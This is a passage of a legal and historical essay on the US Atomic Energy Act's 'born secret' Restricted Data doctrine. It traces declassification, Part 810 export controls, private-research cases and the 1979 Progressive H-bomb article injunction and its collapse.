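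In a 1979 brief, the government's lawyers explained the doctrine by saying that Congress wanted to stop sensitive information from spreading before the United States "had the opportunity to assess its importance" (quoted in Goodale 1979, *'Born Classified'*). This reason makes sense for a discovery as sudden as fission, since an official who must first read and classify a paper may act too late. James Goodale, a lawyer and New York Times Company executive, objected that every invention combines facts that are already public. He wrote that the government's theory would have let it stop a Princeton student from publishing a thesis on how to make an atomic bomb, if it could also show the necessary intent.

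The Act makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign country, or with reason to believe that the data will be used that way. Quist suggests that someone without a security clearance could produce Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it. In 1980, however, DOE witnesses told the House Committee on Government Operations that no statute bans mere possession, and the committee concluded that private citizens don't have to submit their work for clearance. The student could therefore keep her calculation, but she might commit a crime by publishing it.

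Even experts have misunderstood the doctrine. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) is an account by four physicists at a government-funded laboratory who advised on the magazine article that led to the *Progressive* case of 1979. Two of them had felt free to comment on hydrogen bomb design because they had no access to secret information on it and so "could reveal nothing classified". But under the born-secret doctrine, even a correct guess of their own could have been Restricted Data.

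### What Congress meant in 1946

In 1940, before the government imposed any secrecy, American physicists voluntarily began withholding papers on fission, including one with a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, according to Quist, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. But the secrecy also drew the attention of Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, who noticed early in 1942 that the leading American names had disappeared from the journals and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

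Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, from December 1945, would have let basic science circulate freely while allowing the Commission to restrict "related technical information". It also gave the government a complete monopoly on materials. McMahon's committee kept the monopoly but abandoned the distinction between basic science and technical information, which Quist says proved difficult to draw. In April 1946, after news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada, the committee replaced both categories with Restricted Data.

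Historians and lawyers disagree about whether the committee meant to cover private ideas. The best evidence that it did is testimony from Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, who complained that the Espionage Act didn't stop people from passing on militarily valuable information "discovered or developed by private persons". In 1947 the Attorney General told the AEC that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic development, whoever sponsored it, but he admitted that applying the section to private work raised difficulties. He suggested that Congress could remove the doubt by adding words such as "whatever the source or origin". The AEC passed his letter to Congress's atomic energy committee, which did nothing.

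Richard Hewlett, DOE's chief historian, found in a study printed with the House committee's 1980 report that the AEC had "consistently relied" on the doctrine from 1946 to 1975 and had applied it even to ideas "in the mind of a private citizen". Around the same time, Harold Green, an AEC lawyer in the early 1950s, and Mary Cheh, a constitutional scholar, argued that the Act should not be stretched to cover ideas that people reach without government secrets. Alex Wellerstein's 2021 history of nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data*, treats "born secret" as an interpretation that developed around the Act.

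The wording favours the broad reading. In the 1954 Act, the U.S. Congress told readers to take its intent from the words of the definitions, and those words contain no exception for private work. But the Attorney General had proposed adding to them, which suggests they were not that clear, and Congress made no such addition when it rewrote the law in 1954. Legislators probably gave the question little thought, because in 1946 the government was about to own all the fissionable material and nearly all the plants, and they had little reason to expect much private work.

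For years this was right. According to the House committee, the AEC gave a limited number of companies access to Restricted Data and bound them by contract to its secrecy rules. All the Restricted Data produced in the 1950s stayed under the AEC's control, so the AEC never had to find out whether the definition could bind someone who had no contract with it. Government control explains why this part of the law ran smoothly better than the definition does.

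### How declassification narrows the category

Section 142 of the Act requires the Commission to release any data that it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Under the stricter 1946 test, the AEC could release only data whose publication would not adversely affect security at all. The newer wording lets officials accept some risk for the sake of science or industry, but it also requires more judgment. Eric Fygi, DOE's deputy general counsel, described the decision to the House committee as "highly judgmental".

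The AEC began with hundreds of thousands of wartime documents that its staff had to review before release. Quist writes that some of the wartime project's leading scientists developed the first principles for this review. In August 1948 the AEC lifted its restrictions on mathematics, instruments, and research in the physical and biological sciences. It kept them on weapons, fission, and the properties of any element heavier than thorium. Any chemist could apply this last boundary, which kept the properties of uranium and plutonium secret.

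Information about nuclear power remained secret for longer. In 1953 James Beckerley, the AEC's director of classification, told Congress that data on power reactors were "born" classified, partly because reactors can make plutonium for weapons. In April 1955 the AEC set up access permits, which let companies see Restricted Data on civil uses if they accepted its security rules. Over the next few years, it released most data on civilian reactors.

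DOE first put its classification policy into published regulations in 1998. The regulations presume that information in fourteen areas is unclassified, including civilian power reactors and most of the chemistry of reprocessing used fuel. They presume that information in six other areas is classified, including weapon designs, the critical steps in producing nuclear materials, and features found only in military reactors. The part of the definition about producing energy therefore covers almost nothing about civilian power and applies mostly to naval and other military reactors. The part about producing special nuclear material still covers a good deal of enrichment technology.

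Declassification doesn't change the definition of Restricted Data, so an engineer who invents a new reactor fuel still produces data that fits its wording. She can publish because DOE has already declassified the subject. But the 1998 regulations let DOE treat a new idea in a declassified subject as Restricted Data if secrecy is warranted and the idea hasn't spread widely. In 1980, Fygi doubted that DOE could make information Restricted Data again after properly releasing it, and Quist says earlier interpretations of the Act ruled this out.

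In 1954 Congress let the AEC and the Department of Defense move information about the military use of weapons out of Restricted Data and into a category now called Formerly Restricted Data. This information is still secret, but soldiers can see it with an ordinary military clearance. For almost sixty years, information moved this way could not be moved back. In August 2011, Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress to change this because some sensitive design information had ended up in the less protected category, according to FAS's *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"*.

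Congress agreed in January 2013. Section 142, as now codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, lets the two departments return weapon design information to the Restricted Data category if they jointly find, among other things, that it would be better protected there. Aftergood (2012), in *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info*, expected the change to make almost no immediate difference to the public, who can't see either kind of information. He hoped it would eventually help abolish the second category, which complicates the release of historical records.

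Restricted Data doesn't become public through age alone. Many ordinary secrets are declassified automatically after a set period, and the U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions* require a plan to prevent nuclear data from being accidentally released with them. Archivists therefore have to check old files for such data before opening them. In 1979 DOE reviewed 25 patent applications that the Manhattan Project had filed and kept in sealed packages, and found that all of them still contained Restricted Data after more than thirty years. DOE abandoned the applications as unpatentable but kept their contents secret.

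### Private research that met the definition

Private inventors sometimes produce Restricted Data, and DOE has applied the doctrine to their work. In 1979 it renewed 1,117 secrecy orders on patent applications, 76 of them on applications owned by private parties. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, DOE sponsored an order on a private application only when the application contained Restricted Data. The 1979 figures include only inventions that reached the patent office.

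Anyone who made an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy had to report it to DOE within six months or apply for a patent, and DOE would see the application too. The Act offered no compensation specifically to inventors whose work turned out to be Restricted Data, although an inventor under a patent secrecy order could claim damages under another law. Two such claims had reached DOE's compensation board by 1980. The board found one without merit and settled the other, which also rested on the Atomic Energy Act, for $120,000.

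A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it in gas form so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had developed the technique as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, repeated his work at the University of Virginia and described it in a public report in 1960. The American government then decided to keep further centrifuge work secret, but Zippe's report was already in libraries. He returned to Europe, where his design became the basis of a commercial industry.

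Quist reports that the AEC at first gave four American companies access permits to do their own centrifuge research. In the mid-to-late 1960s it asked them to stop, and they did. The AEC had good reason to worry, because a centrifuge plant is smaller and easier to hide than the gaseous diffusion plants the government then used. The research plainly fell under the definition, since a machine for enriching uranium concerns the production of special nuclear material. But the companies had accepted the AEC's secrecy rules in return for their permits and could expect to need its approval for any commercial plant, so their compliance is weak evidence of how the doctrine would work against someone who had made no such agreement.

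**KMS Fusion**, Brueckner's company, was a harder case to classify. Some of his fuel pellets contained no special nuclear material, so the two parts of the definition that depend on the material list did not apply to them. The AEC had to rely on the part about weapons, which it could do because the physics of crushing and burning a small pellet overlaps with that of a hydrogen bomb. The AEC's own laboratories were secretly working on the same idea.

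Brueckner regarded his ideas as his own, but he had also been a consultant to the government's weapons programme, so officials could suspect that they drew on secret work. A material test couldn't have settled where the ideas came from, and neither could the definition of Restricted Data, which applies whatever an idea's source. The AEC eventually let KMS continue under a contract that bound the company to the agency's secrecy rules, much as it had done with reactor companies in the 1950s.

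Brueckner later remembered his patent application as unclassified throughout. But the House committee's record, which is probably more reliable because it gives exact dates, shows that the application counted as Restricted Data when he filed it in July 1970. A secrecy order followed on 16 October. The central ideas of laser fusion became public in 1972, and the government lifted the order on 9 October 1974 under an AEC classification guide for laser fusion. What counted as Restricted Data changed during those years, although Brueckner's pellet and the wording of the Act stayed the same.

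Silex Systems, an Australian company, developed a way to enrich uranium with lasers, called SILEX ("separation of isotopes by laser excitation"). USEC, the company that took over the American government's enrichment business, paid for much of the work because it hoped to use the process. On 26 June 2001 the Secretary of Energy determined that certain information about the process was Restricted Data, although private researchers had produced it.

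According to Quist, this was the first decision under a rule in the 1998 regulations. The rule allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to classify privately produced information as Restricted Data, and requires them to do so personally and in writing. The material term again made the subject easy to identify, because the process was meant to produce enriched uranium. Officials still had to decide which details revealed enough to need protection. They also needed Australia's cooperation, because an American statute alone couldn't protect information held in Sydney. The two governments had already made an agreement on the technology.

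The 1998 rule fits awkwardly with the born-secret doctrine. If the SILEX data had been secret from their creation, the Secretary's signature was legally unnecessary. But it gave the company a date, a document and an identifiable decision-maker, none of which the Act itself provides. DOE made the category more workable for outsiders by adding an official decision that the doctrine does not require.

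### The case for the existing system

In a 1980 letter to the House subcommittee, DOE called the concept "as vital to the protection of the national security today" as it had been after the war, because more countries and terrorist groups might now be able to build a bomb. The argument has some force, since a private discovery can be as dangerous as an official one, and a rule that covered only the government's own files would miss it.

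Defenders can also point out that hardly anyone who works with Restricted Data has to interpret "all data concerning". Officials write guides that divide a subject into topics and specify how to classify each one. A guide on enrichment might list the general principle of a machine as unclassified and the speed of a particular rotor as secret. According to Fygi, a senior official makes the original decision to declassify a topic, and subordinates then check whether a document contains only what that decision released. He described this second step as largely technical and scientific.

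Most people who handle such data are employees with security clearances. They can consult the guide or ask a classification officer, and they have agreed to follow the answer. Two trained reviewers with the same guide will probably agree about most documents, so the rule is fairly easy to administer inside the system. The NRC's gram limits similarly make the term "critical mass" easier to administer, although they are easier to check than the guide.

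The defence is weaker for people outside the classification system. Many guides are themselves secret, so a private physicist can't look up whether her idea is classified. If she asks DOE, the answer may confirm that she has found something important. Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer quoted by Quist, said that the words "born classified" give the classification professional "unanswerable authority".

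In its 1998 regulations, DOE tries to limit that authority. It instructs one official not to classify information, and another to declassify it, if there is "significant doubt" about the need for secrecy. Quist seriously doubts that the Act permits this. If data are born secret, an official who says that they are not Restricted Data is only applying the definition, so doubt about the need for secrecy is irrelevant. That doubt matters only when another official decides whether to release the data under the "undue risk" test. DOE's approach is sensible policy, but it treats the doctrine more loosely than the Act's wording seems to allow.

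### Part 810: controlling know-how sent abroad

Another set of information rules has caused less trouble. Section 57 of the Act forbids Americans to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material abroad without permission. DOE applies this ban through Part 810 of its regulations, which covers unclassified technology and technical help. Because power reactors make plutonium, the rules cover know-how about reactors as well as about enrichment and reprocessing.

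A company that wants to share know-how works through a series of questions:

1. Does the know-how concern one of the nuclear activities that the regulations list? Reactor fuel design does. A steam turbine usually doesn't, since it would run equally well on heat from coal.
2. Is it already public, or the result of basic research? If so, Part 810 does not apply.
3. Where is it going? DOE publishes a list of countries to which companies can send most civilian reactor technology under a general authorisation, with reports to the department afterwards. Other destinations, including China and Russia, need specific permission.
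4. Is it especially sensitive? Enrichment and reprocessing technology needs specific permission wherever it goes.

Before granting specific permission, the Secretary of Energy must find that the activity will not be inimical to American interests, and the State Department must agree. Sharing controlled know-how with a foreign employee inside the United States can count as sending it to that person's country. The rules still require judgment and a lot of paperwork, but a company can usually tell beforehand whether it needs permission.

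Part 810 has been easier to apply partly because its material term ties the information to a physical activity. An engineer can judge whether the know-how would help somebody build or run a plant that makes plutonium or enriched uranium. But the second part of the Restricted Data definition uses almost the same words and has been harder to apply to private work. The difference comes mostly from DOE's additions to Part 810, which include a list of activities, an exemption for public information, a list of countries and a way to get permission. Part 810 also applies when somebody transfers know-how, whereas data can become Restricted Data as soon as somebody thinks of them. Finally, Part 810 affects relatively few companies, and most of them have lawyers and a continuing need for the government's goodwill.

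Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, an American nuclear engineer, recruited experts in the United States to help a Chinese state-owned power company with reactor fuel and instruments, without DOE's permission. In January 2017 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to help produce special nuclear material outside the United States, a charge that did not depend on any of the information being secret. A judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

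## The Progressive case of 1979

In March 1979 the American government asked a court to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The magazine was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. The government's lawyers argued that the article contained Restricted Data, although its author, Howard Morland, said that all his sources were public. Until then the government had applied that category to private work mostly through contracts, access permits and patent secrecy orders. *The Progressive* had signed no agreement with DOE and didn't need anything from it, so the government had to rely on the Act itself.

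A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before publication. American courts are more suspicious of such orders than of punishment after publication, partly because the public can't judge material it never gets to read.

### Morland's research and the draft

Morland was a former air force pilot who had taken a few science courses at university. In 1978 the magazine's editors, Erwin Knoll and Sam Day, asked him to write about government secrecy. He spent six months reading, interviewing DOE officials, and visiting weapons factories and museums. In its review of his 1981 memoir, Kirkus Reviews quotes him as wanting to show the world a real, mechanical bomb, "not a mere idea".

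In February 1979 Day sent a draft of Morland's article to the four physicists who later wrote *Born Secret*. DeVolpi and colleagues found serious technical errors and none of the numbers a designer would need. They thought a country starting from the article would still have to spend billions of dollars on development. They couldn't tell how closely Morland's diagrams resembled a real weapon. One of the four, George Stanford, worried that the article would remove some of the hydrogen bomb's mystique and prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun. Day answered that the mystique didn't deter governments capable of building the bomb, and that its real effect was to keep the public ignorant.

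A graduate student passed another copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who phoned the magazine to urge it not to publish. When the editors refused, he gave the draft to DOE.

On 27 February the magazine sent DOE a copy as well and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. The rest of this account, up to the lawsuit, comes from the findings of fact by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Two DOE officials decided that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. The department's general counsel phoned the editors on 1 March, and an assistant secretary, Duane Sewell, met them the next day. Sewell offered to help rewrite the restricted passages so that the magazine could print the rest. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish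 unless the government promptly got a court order, and the government sued the next day.

### The orders of March 1979

A judge in Madison disqualified himself, so the case went to Judge Robert Warren in Milwaukee. On 9 March, after hearing both sides, Warren issued a temporary restraining order against publishing any Restricted Data in the article. Knoll, in *Wrestling with Leviathan*, complained that Warren issued the order without reading the manuscript. Warren moved the next hearing from 16 to 26 March so that both sides could gather more evidence.

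At that hearing the government asked for a preliminary injunction, which would last until a trial. To get one, it had to show a reasonable chance of winning and a risk of irreparable harm. Warren also had to weigh the public interest and the harm each side would suffer.

Warren said he would grant the injunction if he had to, but first gave the parties a few hours to consider mediation. Two senior weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge would have spent ten days trying to agree on what the magazine should cut. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, had suggested a settlement. The magazine refused. According to The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), the magazine's lawyer said the editors would not compromise their First Amendment rights. Warren granted the injunction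 and ordered the magazine to account for every copy of the article.

The press was slow to support *The Progressive*. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy, personally phoned editors at several large newspapers. *The New York Times* at first called a week or two of restraint tolerable, but by 25 March it had decided that the government had failed to prove its case. *The Washington Post* urged the magazine to make the cuts voluntarily.

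### How Warren read the Act

The government relied on the Act's ban on communicating, transmitting or disclosing Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that it would be used to harm the United States or help another country. Violations carried up to ten years in prison, and another section let the government ask a court to stop a violation before it happened. Warren had to decide whether these rules applied to a magazine.

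The defence had a respectable argument that "communicates" did not include publishing. Goodale pointed out that the government had lost a similar argument in 1971. The Espionage Act mentioned publishing in only three of its eight sections on espionage and censorship, so a judge had concluded that Congress meant "communicate" and "publish" to differ. Goodale thought the drafters of the Atomic Energy Act had probably copied the older law. But the Atomic Energy Act also forbids people to "disclose" Restricted Data, and in ordinary English a magazine that prints a secret discloses it. Goodale did not address that word. Warren wrote that he was convinced the terms covered publishing in a magazine, but gave no reasons.

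The judge dealt with vagueness just as briefly, finding that the statute was neither vague nor too broad "as applied to this case". He was probably right about this case, because an article on the design of hydrogen bombs plainly concerns the design of atomic weapons. But his finding doesn't help someone whose work fits the definition less clearly, such as an engineer writing about a new laser.

The phrase "reason to believe" was harder to apply. The editors argued that they could have no reason to expect harm from facts that other countries already had or could easily get. Knoll swore that he was "totally convinced" publication would benefit the United States. Warren nevertheless found that the defendants had reason to believe it would do harm, so he must have applied an objective test under which their sincere opinion was no defence. He did not explain what had given them that reason. It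 was most likely the warning DOE gave them on 1 and 2 March. If a warning is enough, DOE can create part of the offence by telling an author that it objects.

Warren also loosened the wording slightly. The Act requires reason to believe that the data *will* be used to cause injury or give an advantage, but his main factual finding was that the article *could* help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner.

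### The Pentagon Papers and prior restraint

The Supreme Court had left room for prior restraint in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), when it suggested that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. In 1971 President Nixon's administration tried to use this kind of exception against *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, which were publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Court ruled against the government six to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he would allow a restraint only if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

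Warren gave three reasons for treating the *Progressive* case differently:

1. The Pentagon Papers were history, about events that were three to twenty years old.
2. The government had given no convincing reason in 1971 why publication would harm national security, beyond some embarrassment.
3. Congress had passed a specific statute against disclosing Restricted Data.

The first reason can't rest on age alone, because the United States had exploded its first hydrogen bomb 26 years earlier, before most of the events in the Pentagon Papers. The relevant difference is that a bomb design, unlike most diplomatic advice, can stay useful for decades.

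The statute was a more substantial difference. Several justices in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case had stressed that Congress had given the government no power to seek an injunction against newspapers, and the Atomic Energy Act did provide for injunctions. But a statute can't authorise what the First Amendment forbids. Warren seems to have recognised this, since he also held that he could have granted the injunction without the Act because the likely harm was so great.

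That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Stewart's test. Warren wrote that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, and that only a country with a large industry and talented scientists could build a hydrogen bomb. He thought the article might help such a country avoid some unproductive approaches. Any damage would therefore depend on another government deciding to build the weapon, already having a fission bomb, succeeding sooner because of Morland's article, and then using the weapon or threatening to use it. In 1971 the *Times* had argued for near certainty and a direct chain of causes. Warren found "direct, immediate and irreparable" damage in the acceleration itself, which is a very loose reading of "immediate".

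### The judge's argument about irreversible harm

Warren's best argument compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct his error and a legislature could repeal a bad law. Wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct. He called this difference the "disparity of risk" and reasoned that people need to be alive before they can enjoy freedom of speech.

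The argument has force because it doesn't require the worse outcome to be likely. Warren also argued that delay can matter a great deal, even if other countries would get the hydrogen bomb eventually. Only five countries had it. In the affidavits excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, one government witness said those countries had taken two to nine years to get from a fission explosion to a thermonuclear weapon. As an example of how long experts can miss something simple, Warren noted that French physicists in the late 1930s left an essential feature of a chain reaction out of their equation, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

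But Warren's reasoning would justify suppressing almost anything about nuclear weapons, because a judge can always imagine a path from publication to catastrophe. He never estimated how much the article raised the risk of war. Courts ask for near certainty of harm in prior restraint cases partly so that the mere possibility of a remote disaster doesn't outweigh every present right. His comparison also assumes that the injunction would keep the information from spreading. If somebody else was about to print it, the injunction would restrict the press without making anyone safer.

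Warren also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. The editors reasonably replied that the article was about secrecy. If a reporter with little scientific training could find the government's most closely guarded secret in six months, readers learned something about how well secrecy worked. Without the details, they would have had to take his word for it. But even DeVolpi and colleagues, who sided with the magazine, thought when they read the draft that Morland could have made his point with much less specific material.

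### The scientists on each side

The government's leading scientific witness was Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on American nuclear weapons since the Manhattan Project. He swore that large parts of the text should be Restricted Data because, despite some technical errors, they correctly described how thermonuclear weapons work. He added that he didn't believe scientists outside the government programmes knew these ideas. The heads of the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories supported the government, as did Secretary of Defense Harold Brown, a physicist. Another official admitted in his affidavit that he was not a scientist and had relied on the others.

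The defence also had witnesses from DOE-funded laboratories. Ray Kidder and Hugh DeWitt were physicists at Livermore, and Kidder had once played a large role in designing thermonuclear weapons. Theodore Postol, who co-wrote *Born Secret*, worked at Argonne National Laboratory. He argued that a physicist who looked carefully at an *Encyclopedia Americana* article by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, would quickly reach the same conclusions as Morland. The article included a diagram that, according to DeVolpi and colleagues, nobody had cleared for publication.

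Bethe and the laboratory directors knew how the bomb worked, so they could tell that Morland was largely right, but they had trouble judging how easily somebody without their knowledge could guess it, as one defence affidavit pointed out. Physicists without clearance could say which ideas were easy to find but not which ones were correct. Some couldn't read the article they were testifying about, because the Justice Department refused three of them clearance and two others declined it on principle.

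The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which supported the magazine, suggested that the court appoint its own panel of experts. Warren declined because he thought this would just produce more opinions. But a panel could have asked capable physicists without clearance to work from the open literature, which would have tested directly how hard the ideas were to find. This test would have taken time, though, and the physicists' answers might have become Restricted Data.

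### Public facts that become secret when combined

The government admitted that some of the article's contents were already public. It argued that it could still classify public facts if somebody combined them in a way that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. Its case therefore did not depend on any single statement in the article being new.

An article can reveal something new even if every idea in it is already in print. Suppose books and magazines contain ten plausible ideas about how a machine works, and the real machine uses three of them. There are 120 ways to choose three ideas from ten, so an article that picks the right three gives its readers information that none of the sources did. Similarly, Warren found that the open literature suggested several possible designs but nowhere correctly described the type the United States used.

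He also emphasised the skill an author needs to recognise which facts matter, ask the right questions and make good guesses. His example was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. An ordinary reader could not have worked out Taylor's result from the photograph.

But other people may need the same skill to recognise that the author is right. Morland had made an informed guess, and DeVolpi and colleagues, who were physicists, couldn't tell whether it was correct. An unconfirmed guess is much less useful to a foreign weapons programme than an official design.

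The theory also makes the law hard to follow. An author who takes every fact from a library can't know when the collection becomes Restricted Data, because DOE decides by comparing it with secrets the author can't see. The author can send the work to DOE, as the magazine did, but will get an answer only after creating the data. Goodale's objection that every invention combines public facts is therefore practical as well as principled, since the definition of Restricted Data has no rule for how much combination is too much.

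### Censored affidavits and an official confirmation

The government also censored the legal papers on both sides. Officials put Postol's second affidavit and much of one of Kidder's in the court's secret file. The magazine marked the cuts when it printed excerpts in May 1979. One physicist had written that the discussion of a topic "is in every thermodynamics or statistical mechanics text studied by physics students", and the censor had removed the topic's name. The magazine's lawyers needed clearance to read the secret filings and could not discuss them with their clients.

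These cuts followed from the government's theory. If combining public facts can create a secret, a list of the textbooks that contain those facts may reveal it. The defence had to collect the information to prove that it was public, which risked producing more Restricted Data.

The lawsuit itself also revealed information, because to get an injunction the government had to swear that the article was accurate enough to be dangerous. Bethe stated in a public affidavit that Morland had correctly described the essential design. DeVolpi and colleagues wrote to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, to complain that such affidavits had confirmed something nobody could have deduced from public sources. About five or six weeks later, his committee passed the letter to DOE for comment, and DOE classified it. The *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley,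 printed it anyway. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* counts seven newspapers that did so.

The government could have avoided confirming anything by saying nothing, but then it would have had to let the article appear. It could perhaps have filed all its evidence in secret, but that would have made the proceedings even less open. An inspector who tests a drum and reports that it contains plutonium doesn't have this problem, because the report doesn't give its readers any plutonium.

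### The library reports and the June ruling

The defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction because the secret was already public. By then the parties and the court were discussing three concepts: separate stages, compression and radiation coupling. Warren named all three in his published order of 15 June 1979.

The defendants' best evidence was two secret weapons reports that officials had mistakenly declassified in full. For several years, anyone could read them in the public section of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Staff removed both as soon as they discovered the error. The government agreed that one of the reports revealed all three concepts, and the defendants argued that it could not suppress what it had already made available.

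Warren disagreed. He relied on *Knopf v. Colby*, a 1975 case about a book by former intelligence officials, in which an appeals court held that classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure. The appeals court reasoned that readers discount rumour but would believe an official in a position to know. Warren held that a mistaken declassification did not meet this test.

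By Warren's reasoning, a report could sit on an open shelf for years without being public. That reasoning also fits poorly with the Atomic Energy Act, which excludes "declassified" data from the Restricted Data category. The government could reply that the Act means data released after an official has judged the risk, not data released by clerical error. Warren did not discuss this exclusion in the June order, although the defendants' argument seems to depend on it.

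The defendants also cited recent articles in the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and *Fusion* magazine, and Teller's encyclopedia entry. The government called such material a "literature of speculation". Warren broadly agreed, writing that identifying the three necessary concepts differed from merely mentioning many that might be relevant. In March he had found that possibly two of the concepts were already public. He kept the injunction mainly because he could find a clear account of radiation coupling only in Morland's article.

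According to Knoll, Warren also issued a secret opinion that day, which the defendants still could not read when the magazine's November issue went to press. Knoll wrote that the government later conceded that two of the three concepts were public and said Morland had got the third wrong. If so, the government was defending an injunction over an incorrect account, which can still be "data concerning" weapons, but it is much harder to see how publishing it would cause irreparable harm.

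### The Hansen letter and the government's retreat

Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb as a hobby. Contestants worked from public information, and Hansen sent their entries to DOE for clearance. The first entry DOE classified would win.

Hansen followed the *Progressive* case and objected to it. He put together his own account of the bomb without having seen Morland's, included it in an 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy, and sent copies to several newspapers. DOE classified the letter. On Saturday 15 September the government got an order barring the *Daily Californian* from printing it. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, which the order did not cover, printed the letter in full with a diagram.

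On Monday the Justice Department announced that it would drop both cases. In a wire report in The Daily Collegian, *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979), the department's spokesman, Terrence Adamson, said that the letter had exposed the three concepts the government was trying to protect. He said that this had harmed the United States, but that the material was now in the public domain and the government would no longer oppose its publication.

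The department had effectively changed its test. In June it had persuaded Warren that neither newspaper articles nor reports on a public library shelf had ended the secrecy, and Warren had ruled that only official disclosure could. In September it accepted that an amateur's letter in a local newspaper had ended it. The September view is more realistic about how information spreads, but it gives people who oppose an injunction a strong incentive to publish the secret themselves.

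The appeals court had heard the magazine's case four days before the announcement. It lifted the injunction on 28 September, after more than six months of restraint, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in its November issue. The Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry, and newspapers reported that DOE officials suspected government scientists of leaking secrets to people who had written about the hydrogen bomb. In September 1980 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute anyone. DeVolpi and colleagues later gave a copy of the court's secret file, by then unclassified, to the University of Chicago Libraries.

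Warren had written that only time could tell whether his choice was as stark as it seemed. India claimed to have tested a thermonuclear device in 1998, though many experts doubt that it worked fully, and North Korea claimed one in 2017. No public evidence connects either programme to Morland or Hansen. Both countries had many other sources and decades to work, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove the article was useless to them, but this history gives no support to the fear that publication would quickly produce new thermonuclear powers.

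### What publication does to a secret

Plutonium is the same material, under the same legal definition, however many countries have it. If a thief took a kilogram from an American plant, every other kilogram would still be as useful in a bomb and as worth guarding. By contrast, once the *Madison Press Connection* printed Hansen's letter, the government decided it had nothing more to gain by stopping Morland's article. The article's text had not changed since March, and no official had declassified it before publication elsewhere made the case pointless.

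A missing kilogram of fissile material also leaves a gap in the accounts, at least in principle, though measurement errors may be large. Copying a secret leaves the original in place, so a library cannot detect it by checking its stock. Warren reviewed the evidence on who might have read the two library reports and could not conclude "one way or another" whether foreign scientists or agents had obtained the information.

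Court orders are also poorly suited to restricting an idea that several people can discover independently, because a government can't find everyone who might deduce it in the way it can search a building for plutonium. The injunction bound the editors and Morland, who seem to have taken it seriously, since Knoll says they begged an anonymous caller not to publish a copy he had obtained. The injunction had no effect on Hansen, who was working from his own sources. When another copy turned up in Australia, two American officials flew there to investigate.

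The failure of secrecy mattered less because the material controls remained. The Wisconsin Project's *Seminal Issues as Viewed through the Lens of The Progressive Case*, a speech at a later anniversary conference, notes that Libya had bought a workable fission bomb design on the black market, but argues that its order for about 10,000 centrifuges was the important purchase. Those centrifuges could have produced material for at least ten bombs a year. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so Morland's article would have been no use to a reader without fissile material.

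This difference arises partly because the article described general ideas, without dimensions or manufacturing methods. A complete set of engineering drawings would have saved a foreign government much more work and been far harder for an amateur to reconstruct. Such drawings might have stayed secret for longer, and a court would have had a better reason to restrain their publication.

### Questions the courts left open

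The higher courts never reviewed Warren's reasoning. Earlier in the summer the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit and the Supreme Court had refused to speed up the magazine's appeal. The Seventh Circuit's entry of 1 October, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), consists of little more than the word "dismissed". The court therefore did not decide whether the Act covers publishing, whether Congress can make privately produced ideas secret from their creation, or whether combining public facts creates Restricted Data. Even Warren had found only that publication would *likely* break the law, which is all a preliminary injunction requires.

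The appeals court also left open an argument that the government had introduced late in the case, that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. The *Chicago Tribune* found this argument particularly disturbing because many political disputes depend on technical facts, though the government could say that instructions for a weapon contribute little to political debate. Knoll pointed out that the argument would let the government suppress details of the next nuclear power accident. The accident at Three Mile Island had begun two days after Warren granted the injunction.

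Warren's opinions do not bind other judges, and the appeals court lifted his injunction. But his opinions are still the only detailed American rulings on a prior restraint under the Atomic Energy Act, so a future government would certainly cite them. The magazine's lawyers asked the appeals court to rule on the merits, arguing that the government could otherwise always avoid review by dropping a case once somebody else published the information. In March, Goodale had thought it might be wiser not to press for a final decision. He disliked the born-secret theory but feared that courts in a conservative period might endorse it.

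The government had its own reasons to avoid one. Newspapers reported that most of the Justice Department lawyers on the case had urged the Attorney General to drop it. DeVolpi and colleagues thought that the Hansen letter let the government drop the case without damaging the doctrine, which DOE continued to apply.

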